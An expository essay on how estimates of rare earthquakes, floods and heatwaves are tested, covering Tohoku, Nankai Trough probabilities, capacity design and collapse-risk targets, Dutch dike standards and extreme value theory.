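*Validation of earthquake ground-motion models in southern California, USA, using precariously balanced rocks* (Rood, Rood and colleagues, 2023) compares ground-motion models with 20 rocks between about 1,000 and 50,000 years old. None of the models was consistent with the survival of all 20. Removing the model that conflicted with the most rocks reduced the mean estimate of shaking by 2–7% and the range of estimates by 10–36% for a return period of 2,475 years. The narrower range may be no more accurate, because every remaining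 model also conflicted with at least one rock. The remaining models may share an error, perhaps in the estimates of how often the faults break.

Rood, Stafford and Rood returned to Lovejoy Buttes in *San Andreas fault earthquake hazard model validation using probabilistic analysis of precariously balanced rocks* (2024). They used Bayes's rule to reweight each path by the chance it gave that all five rocks they studied would survive, instead of deleting paths below a cut-off. In the earlier example, a model in which shaking strong enough to topple the rock occurs every 20,000 years on average gives the rock a survival chance of e^(−1), about 8,100 times the chance under the 2,000-year model. If the two models began with equal weights, their weights would end up in that ratio.

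For a return period of 10,000 years, the mean estimate at Lovejoy Buttes fell by 65% and the range by 72%. The team recognised that such large reductions are evidence of a serious flaw in the original model. But reweighting can only shift weight among the paths already in the tree, so if all of them are wrong, most of the weight will go to the least wrong one. In *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for LA*, Anna Rood told Cano Bordajandi that the mismatch raises important questions about how well scientists understand earthquakes.

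Standing rocks can only show that an estimate is too high, so the studies could not have raised the estimated hazard. Seismologists need traces of past disasters, or a new disaster, to discover that an estimate is too low.

### The 2011 Tohoku earthquake

Before 2011, Japanese government seismologists estimated a 99% probability that an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 would occur off Miyagi, on the north-eastern Tohoku coast, within 30 years. They divided the offshore trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan, into segments, and assumed that the segments would not all break together. The largest earthquakes they expected there had magnitudes between 7 and 8. Engineers used a similar forecast of the largest tsunami to design the coast's defences, which included sea walls up to 10 metres high.

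On 11 March 2011 five fault segments broke together in a magnitude 9 earthquake. It released about 150 times the energy of the expected earthquake. The tsunami overtopped the sea walls, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant's original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and its operator had since raised the figure to about 6 metres. The floodwater at the site reached 14 to 15 metres above sea level, and three reactors melted down.

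The shaking was also stronger than expected. According to Stein and colleagues, the 2010 national hazard map gave the area less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years of shaking at "6-lower" on the Japanese intensity scale, which can damage well-built structures. That is an average of less than once in 30,000 years, but shaking that strong occurred within two years.

Both data and theory had seemed to support the mistaken limit on magnitude. A 1980 comparison of trenches around the world had found magnitude 9 earthquakes only where young seabed was sinking quickly. This was plausible because young, buoyant seabed might press harder against the plate above. The seabed off Tohoku is old, which seemed to support a lower limit there. But magnitude 9 earthquakes occur less than once a decade worldwide, so a few decades of good measurements were not enough to show where they could happen. The pattern failed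 an out-of-sample test in 2004, when a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the theoretical maximum was about 8. The correlation disappeared with newer data.

Geologists had also found deposits in Tohoku from a large tsunami in 869, and stone tablets in some villages marked how high past waves had reached. Satellite positioning showed that strain was building up faster than it would if the plates were mostly sliding past each other without earthquakes. Officials had not yet worked these findings into the map. The deposits and tablets could have extended Tohoku's record to before instruments existed, as ice cores do for climate scientists.

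### Was the method wrong or the map?

Robert Geller, one of the three critics, had argued in 2011 that the map and its methods were "flawed and should be discarded". He pointed out that every Japanese earthquake since 1979 that killed ten or more people struck where the map showed a relatively low probability. Stein, Geller and Liu repeated the criticism in an opinion piece that year. In their longer 2012 review, they added earthquakes in China, Haiti and New Zealand that also shook the ground harder than hazard maps suggested.

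In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) replied that the opinion piece confused where earthquakes occur with how strongly the ground shakes at a given place. A hazard map gives the probability of shaking at each site. Whether an earthquake kills ten people also depends on how many live nearby, how strong their buildings are and whether a tsunami follows.

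Low-probability areas can also produce most of the earthquakes without contradicting a hazard map. If one district has a 60% chance of strong shaking in 30 years and a hundred others each have a 1% chance, the hundred should together average one such event, compared with 0.6 in the first district. A list of disasters leaves out the low-hazard places that had none. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons starting from large earthquakes have this bias.

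A fairer test counts how often shaking exceeds a given level across many sites, including those that had no strong shaking. Before 2011, Japanese researchers ran this test at 1,028 recording stations over ten years, and the share of stations with strong shaking was reasonably close to the average predicted probability. A similar test at 68 Italian stations over 30 years found more strong shaking than predicted. Neither result is decisive, because one earthquake affects many stations at once, so the stations are not independent. The Japanese test also covered ten years without a magnitude 9 earthquake, so it could not check predictions of the shaking from one.

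Hanks and colleagues are right that Geller's list of fatal earthquakes is a poor test of the map, but that does not justify the assumptions used for Tohoku. An unlikely event can occur without refuting a model that allowed for it, but the mapmakers had wrongly assumed that the segments would not break together. The mistake was in the inputs, because the summation formula would have worked just as well with a magnitude 9 earthquake in the list of sources.

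However, that defence has the same weakness as Kidder's argument about "thoroughly tested" warheads: if it were accepted, no failure could count against the method. Stein and colleagues proposed that mapmakers state their uncertainties and test each map against simple alternatives, such as one that assigns the same hazard everywhere in a region. Mulargia, Philip Stark and Geller (2017) went further, arguing that people should stop using the method because nobody had validated it by objective testing. But engineers would still need a figure for the shaking a building must withstand, and any other way of choosing it would rest on the same short record.

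### Two probabilities for the Nankai Trough

Japan's hazard map had shown the greatest danger further south, along the Nankai Trough, where earthquakes of about magnitude 8 to 9 have struck at least nine times since 684, most recently in 1946. The government put the probability of another within 30 years at about 80% until September 2025, when it replaced this figure with two ranges, "60% to 90% or higher" and 20% to 50%. According to JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), this was the first time the government's Earthquake Research Committee had published two probabilities for a single earthquake.

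The higher figure depends on measurements from Murotsu, a harbour that rises during each great earthquake. In the time-predictable model, a larger slip releases more strain, so the next earthquake takes longer to come. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025) gives revised estimates of the harbour's rise of 1.83 metres in 1707, 1.13 metres in 1854 and 1.02 metres in 1946.

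The model fits both intervals between earthquakes. The next earthquake came 147 years after the first uplift and 91 years after the second, which in both cases is one year for every 12.4 millimetres of uplift. At that rate, the 1.02 metres of uplift in 1946 would correspond to a wait of 82 years, until 2028. But the match rests on only two intervals, and the two older uplift measurements each have a standard deviation of about half a metre. If the rate is calculated from the 1707 uplift and the interval that followed it, lowering that uplift by half a metre moves the predicted date to 2060, and raising it by the same amount moves the date to 2010.

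The committee's new calculation includes these errors, which the old one ignored, and also allows strain to build up unevenly. The lower figure comes from the model the committee uses for most other offshore earthquakes, which uses only the earthquakes' dates and assumes that each one releases the same amount of strain. Five intervals between earthquakes since 1361 average 117 years, which would put the next earthquake around 2063. Both published ranges are 70% intervals, so each has a 30% chance of missing the true probability even if its model is right.

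The committee found no scientific reason to prefer either model. It had reached the same conclusion in 2013, but put only the higher figure in the main text of that evaluation. It left the lower figure, then 10% to 30%, in the explanatory notes. Because the committee used the time-predictable model only for Nankai, part of the difference between Nankai and other regions came from the choice of method.

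Local officials found the change hard to explain. The mayor of Shizuoka called the two figures "extremely confusing", Tokyo Weekender reported. The committee advised authorities to emphasise the higher figure when they need a single number, on the principle of acting when in doubt. The government was still quoting that figure in July 2026, according to South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026). The committee's advice is reasonable for evacuation planning, since both figures fall in its highest danger category, which starts at 26%.

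Even the earthquake would do little to show which model is better. At the midpoint of each range, an earthquake within 30 years is about twice as likely under the higher figure as under the lower one. Seismologists would need several more earthquakes to tell the models apart with any confidence, and five more would take almost 600 years at the average interval since 1361.

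## Designing buildings for shaking beyond the record

Builders on the Nankai coast have to choose a strength for each building before seismologists agree on a probability, and the shaking may be stronger than anyone estimated. Engineers can limit the harm from a wrong estimate by controlling how a building fails.

### Choosing where a building will yield

Making every building strong enough to escape damage in the worst earthquake would cost too much. Building codes therefore let engineers design for smaller forces and accept some permanent bending. In *Capacity Design of Reinforced Concrete Frames for Ductile Earthquake Performance*, Armstrong expected that a major earthquake would push a frame with the strength required by New Zealand's code "well beyond yield". Yield is the point at which steel starts to stretch permanently. Ductile parts can stretch a long way before they break, while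 brittle parts, such as a concrete column with too little steel in it, fail suddenly.

In capacity design, which New Zealand engineers did much to develop, the designer chooses which parts will yield, makes them ductile and makes everything else stronger. Suppose a chain has one ductile link that should yield at a pull of 100 units but might be up to 25% stronger than specified. If every brittle link can carry 130 units, no pull on the chain will break one, because the ductile link starts to stretch at 125 at most. The designer therefore needs to know the links' relative strengths but not the size of the pull.

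In a frame, the ductile links are usually the ends of the beams and the feet of the ground-floor columns. Engineers wrap the steel there in closely spaced hoops. They also make the columns stronger than the beams, so that the beams yield first and spread the sideways movement over all the floors. If the columns of one storey yielded at both top and bottom instead, that storey would take most of the movement and could collapse. Using stronger steel than specified in the beams is therefore dangerous, because it may cause the columns to fail first.

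Capacity design limits the force on the brittle parts but not how far the ductile parts must stretch. Those parts still stretch further in stronger shaking, so engineers also need to know how likely a building is to collapse at each level of shaking.

### From shaking to a collapse rate

A fragility curve gives the probability of collapse at each level of shaking. Engineers usually describe it with two numbers. The median capacity θ is the shaking that would bring down half of all such buildings, and β is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of capacity. The chance of collapse at shaking level *a* is Φ(ln(*a*/θ)/β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With β = 0.6, about two-thirds of buildings have capacities between 0.55θ and 1.8θ.

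Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007), in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, give two main reasons for this spread. Two earthquakes with the same measured intensity can shake a building in different patterns, and one may do more damage. Materials and workmanship also vary, and engineers seldom know the details of a particular building.

To get a yearly collapse rate, engineers multiply the rate of each level of shaking by the chance of collapse at that level and add up the results. If the hazard curve is a power law, λ(*a*) = *k*₀*a*^(−*k*), the sum has a simple solution:

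λ_collapse = λ(θ) × exp(*k*²β²/2)

For *k* = 2, shaking twice as strong is four times as rare. With β = 0.6, the second factor is exp(0.72), or about 2.05. If every building collapsed at exactly θ, the collapse rate would be λ(θ), so uncertainty about capacity alone roughly doubles the risk.

Uncertainty about a building's capacity raises its average collapse rate because weaker shaking is much more common than stronger shaking. Suppose a building is equally likely to have half or twice the expected capacity. It would collapse four times as often as expected with half the capacity, and a quarter as often with twice the capacity. The average is 2.125 times the expected rate.

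Real hazard curves get steeper as the shaking gets stronger, so the formula can be far off. In *Error Estimation of Closed-Form Solution for Annual Rate of Structural Collapse*, Bradley and Dhakal tested the formula in four cases with the hazard curve for Christchurch, New Zealand. It overestimated the collapse rate by between 16% and a factor of about seven. They had measured the slope *k* at the median capacity, but most of the risk comes from weaker shaking. *Accurate application and higher-order solutions of the SAC/FEMA probabilistic format* (Vamvatsikos, 2012) reports an estimate of 0.0050 a year for a site in Los Angeles, compared with an exact answer of 0.0015. Measuring the slope at somewhat weaker shaking gave 0.0014. A computer can easily do the full sum, so the formula is more useful for understanding the risk than for calculating it.

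### Where the American targets come from

US building codes rely on the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard ASCE 7. For most sites, it sets the design shaking so that an ordinary building has a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years. *Development of Risk-Targeted Earthquake Ground Motions for use in ASCE 7* (Luco, 2011) sets out the calculation, which assumes a fragility curve with β = 0.6 and a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped shaking. Engineers call this mapped shaking the maximum considered earthquake, although stronger shaking is possible. They design for two-thirds of it and rely on the building's reserve strength for the rest.

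The two targets are consistent. A 10% chance of collapse at the mapped shaking puts the median capacity at exp(1.28 × 0.6), or about 2.16 times that shaking. Suppose the mapped shaking has a 2% chance of occurring in 50 years, a rate of about 0.0004 a year, and *k* is 2. Shaking at the median capacity then occurs about 4.7 (2.16²) times less often. Multiplying its rate by 2.05 gives 0.00018 collapses a year, or a 0.9% chance of collapse in 50 years.

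| Shaking, relative to the maximum considered earthquake | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds (the design level) | 2.5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 45% |

The chance of collapse rises gradually as shaking gets stronger, but an individual building may still have a threshold beyond which it fails abruptly, as a warhead does. The curve is smooth because nobody knows each building's threshold.

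Both targets were based on estimates of how buildings designed to existing rules would perform, not on a judgement of how much risk people should accept. For most of the country, earlier maps used shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Luco and colleagues calculated that buildings designed to those maps had a 1.1% chance of collapse in 50 years at a site near San Francisco and 0.7% at one near Memphis. The risks differed because the sites' hazard curves had different shapes. They chose 1% as the target because it was a round number close to the average in the western states. To equalise the risk, they raised the mapped shaking at the San Francisco site by 4% and lowered it at the Memphis site by 19%. The 10% target came from computer models of buildings that met the existing code. The code's commentary had said only that collapse would have a "low likelihood".

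A contributor to Structure magazine (2015) thought 10% was about right because there was no dramatic evidence that buildings designed to the previous standard were especially prone to collapse. But the contributor acknowledged that the United States had little recent experience of severe shaking, and asked whether 10% was safe enough.

The targets also do not hold everywhere. Close to some major faults, the maps cap the shaking at a lower value, which leaves a calculated risk of mostly 2–3% in 50 years. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) reports that the standard fragility curve can also be too optimistic where earthquakes differ greatly from those it is based on.

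### Has anyone checked the 10%?

Engineers use FEMA P-695, a procedure published by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, to estimate collapse probabilities. They design a range of typical buildings and simulate each one's response to 44 recorded ground motions, scaling up every recording until the model collapses. The median capacity is the shaking intensity at which half the recordings cause collapse. Engineers widen the curve relating intensity to collapse probability to account for uncertainty in the design rules, the test data and the model itself.

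*Evaluation of the FEMA P-695 Methodology* (Kircher, Deierlein and colleagues, 2010) found that approved structural systems generally met the intended level of safety, with some exceptions. The study compared the code with models, not with collapsed buildings. The exceptions were useful because many were low, stiff buildings, which make up over 90% of US buildings. In the models, most of these had more than a 10% chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake, but engineers had seen few such collapses.

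Kircher, Filiatrault and colleagues (2020), in *Solutions to the Short-Period Building Performance Paradox*, checked the models against safety inspections made after the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles, in districts with about 220,000 newer wooden buildings. Where the shaking matched the maximum considered earthquake for a high-hazard area, inspectors had red-tagged about 1% of the buildings as unsafe to enter. Fewer had collapsed, since some red-tagged buildings were badly damaged but still standing. After allowing for errors in the data, the researchers set upper limits on the collapse rate of 2% for one-storey wooden buildings and 5% for taller ones. Too few modern masonry and steel buildings had collapsed for them to set limits for those types.

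The models improved when the team used more realistic limits on how far a building could sway and included parts that designers ignore, such as stucco and plasterboard. The old pattern then reversed, and stiffer buildings became safer in the models. But the team had used the Northridge data as a benchmark while improving the models, so the better agreement is not an out-of-sample test.

Northridge also could not test buildings under the strongest shaking. In FEMA's *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High-Seismic Regions* (2024), engineers simulated about 800 buildings of four structural types. The calculated chance of collapse rose with the mapped shaking and exceeded 10% in the areas of highest hazard, even though the code requires proportionally stronger buildings there. Stronger shaking moves a building further, but extra strength hardly increases how far it can move before it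 collapses. One type of braced steel frame reached its limit when a storey had moved sideways by about 10% of its height, however strong the frame was. About 43 million people live in these very high-seismic regions. The engineers recommended designing buildings there for higher forces and noted that doing nothing would mean accepting a higher risk.

These results may also be wrong, because the models describe larger movements than most experiments have reached. The Applied Technology Council's *Report Highlights*, which summarise the study of low buildings, warn that many laboratory tests stop well short of the movements at which buildings collapse.

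### Shaking full-size buildings

A few laboratories can shake a complete building until it falls. In September 2007, researchers at E-Defense, a giant shaking table in Japan, tested a four-storey steel frame that met the current Japanese code. They replayed a recording from the 1995 Kobe earthquake at increasing strength (Suita, Yamada and colleagues, 2008, *Collapse Experiment on 4-Story Steel Moment Frame*).

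At 40% of the recording's strength, equal to a severe design earthquake, the whole frame swayed and yielded as its designers had intended. It remained standing at 60%, although a column had begun to weaken. At full strength, about 2.5 times the design level, the ground-floor columns buckled at both ends. Within 0.08 seconds the movement shifted from the whole frame to the ground floor, which collapsed less than a second later.

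The researchers had predicted this kind of collapse. Steel gets stronger as it stretches, so the yielding beams could pass more force to the columns than the columns could bear. The test confirmed the prediction, but it is a less reliable measure of how much shaking the building could withstand, because earlier runs had already damaged it. An undamaged building might have withstood stronger shaking.

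Older designs can fail in a more brittle way. *Collapse Test on a Full-scale Six-story Reinforced Concrete Building Structure* (Shirai, Matsumori and Kabeyasawa, 2007) reports that a concrete building of 1970s design collapsed on the same table when its short ground-floor columns and a wall failed in shear. In 2010, researchers shook two modern four-storey concrete buildings there almost to collapse. UT Austin's *Full-Scale Building Tests on World’s Largest Earthquake Shaking Table* reports severe damage to the walls and the joints between beams and columns.

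In 2023 a team in San Diego tested a ten-storey timber building with walls that rock instead of yielding. Tensioned steel rods pull the walls upright after an earthquake, and replaceable parts absorb the energy. DesignSafe's *NHERI Tallwood* (2025) reports no detectable structural damage after 88 simulated earthquakes, many stronger than the code requires. Shiling Pei, who led the project, said such a building could be "essentially" earthquake-proof if designed right.

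That goes further than the evidence, because all 88 runs tested the same building under different shaking. The building also did not collapse, so the runs could not show how or when it would fail. To get the design into ASCE 7, whose next revision is due in 2028, the team is simulating buildings of 3 to 18 storeys with the P-695 procedure. The code will therefore depend on models for most of the buildings it covers.

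### When real earthquakes exceeded the design level

A magnitude 6.2 earthquake tested capacity design on 22 February 2011, when it struck almost beneath Christchurch, New Zealand. Park (2000), in *Improving the Resistance of Structures to Earthquakes*, had discussed the likelihood of a major earthquake there, but nobody had mapped the fault that broke. In the city centre, the shaking exceeded the 500-year level that engineers used for ordinary buildings. Although the hazard estimate had failed, most modern buildings stood. Many had yielded too badly to repair economically, and crews demolished more than a thousand buildings in the centre. Capacity design had protected the people inside but not the buildings, and this limitation is a large part of the appeal of rocking walls.

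The Christchurch earthquake of February 2011 killed 185 people, 133 of them in two office buildings. One dated from the 1960s, before capacity design. The other, the CTV building, dated from the 1980s, and a royal commission found that its design did not meet the building standards of the time. Its columns lacked the steel they needed to be ductile. The building had survived a larger but more distant earthquake five months earlier, and inspectors had let people back in. The shaking at the site had been too weak then to require ductility, so it did not expose the flaw.

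Türkiye had good building rules, but many builders ignored them. Earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 struck on 6 February 2023 and killed more than 50,000 people in the country. In parts of the city of Antakya, the shaking exceeded the design level, so a collapse there did not by itself prove that anyone had broken the code. But the code had required ductile frames since the 1990s, and investigators found weak concrete, missing hoops and illegally added floors in many collapsed buildings. In 2018 the government had let owners legalise unauthorised buildings for a fee. After 72 people died in the Isias Hotel in Adıyaman, a court convicted its owner and others of negligence.

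To separate the effects of bad construction from those of underestimated shaking, investigators have to compare the collapse rates of compliant and non-compliant buildings that shook equally hard. Lists of defects in collapsed buildings do not show how much the defects mattered, because many buildings that stayed standing had them too.

Myanmar's earthquake of 28 March 2025 surprised seismologists less, because they had already identified a stretch of the Sagaing fault that had not broken for a long time and could produce an earthquake of nearly magnitude 8. The earthquake had a magnitude of 7.7 and killed more than 3,700 people. Myanmar had only recently written a national building code and did little to enforce it, so a better forecast of the shaking would have changed few buildings.

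The same earthquake swayed towers in Bangkok, about 1,000 kilometres away, where soft clay amplifies the slow waves that affect tall buildings most. Only one tower collapsed, an unfinished government office block, killing about 90 people. A Thai inquiry blamed faults in the design and construction of the walls around its lifts and stairs. The other towers survived similar shaking, so an underestimated hazard is unlikely to explain the collapse. But their survival does not show that they would withstand a stronger earthquake closer to the city.

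## Building sea defences for floods rarer than the record

A sea dike has less margin for error than a ductile building, which can survive stronger shaking than its designers expected. Once water pours over the dike, the land behind it floods, so its builders have to decide how high the sea might rise. Until the early twentieth century, Dutch engineers made each dike high enough to hold back the highest flood recorded there.

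On 1 February 1953 a North Sea storm raised the water in the south-western Netherlands far above any known level. The dikes broke in 67 places, more than 1,800 people died, and the damage came to about a tenth of the country's yearly output. The government appointed a Delta Commission, which recommended that the defences of Central Holland withstand a water level with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. Reliable tide measurements went back only to 1888, so the commission had to estimate this level from 65 years of data.

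### Extending a straight line

In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder worked out how often high tides at Hook of Holland had exceeded each level between 1888 and 1937. Plotted on a logarithmic scale against height, the frequencies fell close to a straight line. The probability that the sea rises above a height *h* in a given year is then *ce*^(−α*h*), where *c* and α are constants, so each equal increase in height divides the probability by the same factor. The line showed no sign of bending towards an upper limit.

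In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), the mathematician David van Dantzig conceded that nobody had grounds to assume the line relating flood height to probability would hold indefinitely, but he had nothing better. He also noticed that the highest floods tended to be higher than the line implied, perhaps because they came from a different type of storm. When his colleagues analysed only storms that had followed similar paths, the rise in water level that halves the probability increased from 21 to 25 centimetres. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes about 6.6 halvings, so this change adds about 27 centimetres to the gap between those two flood levels. The line they settled on puts the 1-in-10,000 level at about 5.0 metres.

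### Weighing the cost of a dike against the losses

Van Dantzig also asked what height would be worth paying for. Suppose the sea has a yearly probability *p*₀ of breaking the existing dike. Raising the dike by *X* metres reduces this to *p*₀*e*^(−α*X*). If a flood destroys property worth *V*, and money earns interest at a rate *r*, a fund that could pay for all expected future losses would have to hold *p*₀*e*^(−α*X*)*V*/*r*. Building costs a fixed sum plus *k* for each metre. The total is lowest when one more metre would cost as much as it saves in expected losses, which gives

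*X* = (1/α) ln(α*p*₀*V*/(*rk*))

Van Dantzig's most cautious values were a 0.38% yearly chance of a flood above the existing dike height of 4.25 metres, 10 billion guilders of property at risk, a cost of 42 million guilders for each metre of added height, α = 2.6 per metre, and an interest rate of 2% after subtracting economic growth. These give *X* = ln(118)/2.6, or about 1.8 metres, which would raise the dikes to about 6.1 metres. He then allowed for the dikes sinking relative to the sea and doubled *V* to include human lives and the disruption of a flood. Together these changes increased the height to 6.73 metres. He thought this combination too pessimistic and considered about 6.00 metres safe enough.

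Because of the logarithm, doubling *V* raises the dikes by only 27 centimetres. This low sensitivity helps because van Dantzig found no satisfactory way to value a life. Any sum he considered acceptable would have made a barely perceptible difference to the height. He saw no sense in adding a centimetre for the people behind the dikes, and left the choice to the authorities.

On his line, the sea would exceed 6.00 metres only about once in 200,000 years. That is less strict than it looks beside the commission's 1 in 10,000, because his height is the level at which a dike may break, while the commission's is one that a dike must withstand safely.

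Eijgenraam pointed out a flaw in the calculation half a century later, in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*. Van Dantzig kept the flood probability the same after each renewal of the dikes, although the property behind them would become more valuable. Under some conditions it is better to keep the expected yearly loss within a fixed range, which requires the flood probability to fall as the country gets richer.

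The Dutch have since changed what they regulate. The older standards applied to water levels with a yearly chance of between 1 in 250 and 1 in 10,000, and dealt mainly with water flowing over the top of a dike. But a dike can also fail at a lower water level if water seeps underneath and washes out the sand. For one area beside the Meuse with about 420,000 inhabitants, engineers put the probability of flooding above 1 in 100 a year, mostly because of this kind of failure.

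Since 1 January 2017, Dutch law has set a maximum probability of flooding for each section of dike. Nobody behind the main defences should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood, and the standards are stricter where a flood would kill many people or do great economic damage (Delta Programme, *New flood risk management standards bill passed by House of Representatives*, 2016). *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* reports that an updated version of van Dantzig's method agrees well with the economic calculations behind these standards for 73 dike sections, but this comparison does not test either calculation against actual floods. According to de Valk (2024), checking the defences against the new standards requires estimates of sea levels with return periods of up to ten million years. The extrapolation has become a thousand times longer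 since the 1950s, while the tide record has only about doubled in length.

### Why extremes follow one family of distributions

Wemelsfelder used a straight line because it fitted. Extreme value theory gives a mathematical reason to expect the highest values to follow a particular kind of curve, much as the central limit theorem explains why sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.

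If each of *n* independent quantities stays below *x* with probability *F*(*x*), the largest of them stays below *x* with probability *F*(*x*)^*n*. For the exponential distribution, *F*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−*x*), and the largest of *n* values grows roughly as ln *n*, so we write *x* = ln *n* + *z*. The probability that the largest value stays below *x* is then (1 − *e*^(−*z*)/*n*)^*n*, which approaches exp(−*e*^(−*z*)) as *n* increases. Statisticians call this limit the Gumbel distribution.

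Other starting distributions can lead to other limits, but the choice is small. The highest tide of a century is also the highest of its ten decade maxima. Taking maxima of maxima may therefore shift or stretch the limiting distribution, but cannot change its form. Only one family has this property, the generalised extreme value distribution:

*G*(*z*) = exp{−[1 + ξ(*z* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ moves the whole curve up or down, and the scale σ stretches it. The shape ξ determines how fast the probability falls at the extreme end. If ξ is negative, values cannot exceed μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, which has no upper limit, but the probabilities of extreme values fall exponentially. If ξ is positive, the probabilities fall more slowly, so very large values are much more likely.

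The return level *z_T*, the height that the yearly maximum exceeds with probability 1/*T*, follows from setting *G*(*z_T*) = 1 − 1/*T*:

*z_T* = μ + (σ/ξ){[−ln(1 − 1/*T*)]^(−ξ) − 1}

For ξ = 0 this becomes μ − σ ln[−ln(1 − 1/*T*)]. Suppose the yearly highest tides at some port have a location of 2.0 metres and a scale of 0.3 metres.

| Shape ξ | 100-year level | 10,000-year level | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
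| −0.1 | 3.11 m | 3.81 m | 5.0 m |
| 0 | 3.38 m | 4.76 m | none |
| +0.1 | 3.75 m | 6.54 m | none |

The three curves differ by about 0.6 metres at the 100-year level, which a century of measurements might just reach, and by 2.7 metres at the 10,000-year level. Real records seldom determine the shape parameter to within 0.1. Sisson, Pericchi and Coles (2005), in *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards*, estimated it at 0.24 from 35 years of rainfall data in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with a standard error of 0.20. About 65 years of data from Lake Managua in Nicaragua gave 0.21, with a standard error of 0.11.

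Using the middle curve understates the risk, because the errors on either side do not cancel. A wall 4.76 metres high has a yearly chance of overtopping of almost zero, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 685, depending on which of the three shapes is right. If the shapes are equally likely, the average is about 1 in 1,900, and nearly all of that comes from the case where ξ is positive. Uncertainty about a building's strength raises its expected collapse rate in the same way.

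The theorem also assumes that the quantities come from one unchanging distribution, that they depend on each other only weakly, and that a limit exists. In practice, one storm can raise several tides in a row, winter differs from summer, and the climate changes. The result is exact only as *n* becomes infinite, whereas a year has a few hundred tides. For Lake Managua, Sisson and colleagues had only monthly values, so each yearly maximum was the largest of twelve. And if the worst floods come from a type of storm missing from the record, even a curve that fits the recorded storms well may be wrong.

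### Venezuela, 1999

On 15 December 1999, more than 410 millimetres of rain fell in one day at Maiquetía airport on the coast of Venezuela, almost three times the previous record. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, give an estimated death toll of 30,000. Earlier analyses of extreme rainfall there had given no particular cause for concern.

Engineers in the region usually used the Gumbel distribution, which means assuming that ξ is exactly zero. Coles and Pericchi, and later Sisson and colleagues, dropped that assumption and made several other changes. None of the estimates below uses the 1999 rainfall.

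| Method | Return period of 410 mm in a day |
|---|---|
| Gumbel, single best fit | 17.6 million years |
| Full family, single best fit | 4,280 years |
| Full family, averaged over all plausible parameters | 660 years |
| The same, using all days of heavy rain instead of yearly maxima | 260 years |
| The same, with separate wet and dry seasons | about 130 years |

A day with a return period of 130 years has about a one in three chance of occurring in any 50 years. Coles and Pericchi concluded that naive use of extreme value methods can create "a false sense of security".

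They had the advantage of hindsight. An analyst who knows that a disaster has happened, and can choose among several reasonable methods, will tend to find one that makes it look likely. Their preferred method also gives higher estimates almost everywhere. For San Juan, Sisson and colleagues calculated a 1,000-year daily rainfall of about 1,400 millimetres, compared with 312 for the best Gumbel fit, and acknowledged that hydrologists might consider such amounts physically unrealistic. They also admitted that statisticians can easily recommend caution when somebody else pays for the larger structures. As with earthquake hazard maps, a fair test of such estimates would need later records from many sites.

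The Gumbel estimate is implausible even after allowing for hindsight. Ten thousand independent rain gauges would together record a 17.6-million-year event only about once in 1,760 years. At Lake Managua, the Gumbel fit also gave a return period of more than 800,000 years for the inflow from Hurricane Mitch, which struck the year before the Venezuelan floods.

### A heatwave above the upper limit

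Curves fitted to temperature records usually have a negative shape parameter, and therefore an upper limit. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) averaged the daily maximum temperature over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. They fitted a curve to the hottest day of each year up to 2020, allowing for global warming. It matched the data very well and had an upper limit of 35.5°C, give or take 1.3°C. In late June 2021 the average reached 39.7°C, 5.7°C above the previous record. The heat killed an estimated 619 people in British Columbia alone.

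Philip and colleagues tried two other fits. When they still left out the 2021 temperature but rejected any curve that made it impossible, the return period was at least 10,000 years, and the curve fitted the earlier years noticeably worse. When they included 2021 like any other year, the return period was about 1,000 years, with a lower bound of 100 years. They used the 1,000-year estimate but acknowledged that none of the three fits was fully satisfactory. With the same 70-odd years of data, the 2021 temperature could therefore be judged impossible, a once-in-10,000-years event or rarer, or a once-in-1,000-years event, depending on how the fit treated that one observation.

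The heatwave may just have been very bad luck. It covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so a similar one could have struck some sixty other areas. If each area has a heatwave this rare once in 1,000 years, one should occur somewhere about every 15 years, and people study the place where it did. Alternatively, feedbacks that had not mattered in earlier heatwaves may have made this one hotter, in which case the old curve did not apply to it. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes ingredients familiar from past heatwaves, several of them at record strength, which fits either explanation.

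Weather forecasters did predict the unprecedented temperatures several days ahead, as Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining the unexplainable*. Their models rely on the laws of physics, so they did not need data from an earlier heatwave of that strength. Such a forecast gives enough time to open cooling centres, but people designing a hospital need to know decades ahead what heat it might face.

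### Where more data can come from

Zhang and colleagues tried pooling data from weather stations. When they fitted a separate curve to each of 438 stations, using data up to 2020 and allowing only for greenhouse gases, the 2021 temperatures exceeded the estimated upper limit at more than 38% of them. Allowing for drought, El Niño and urban growth reduced this share to 28%. They then assumed that the curves change smoothly from place to place, so that data from nearby stations could improve each station's estimate, and the share fell to 10.3%. Finally, they allowed for one heatwave affecting many stations at once, and the share fell to 3.4%.

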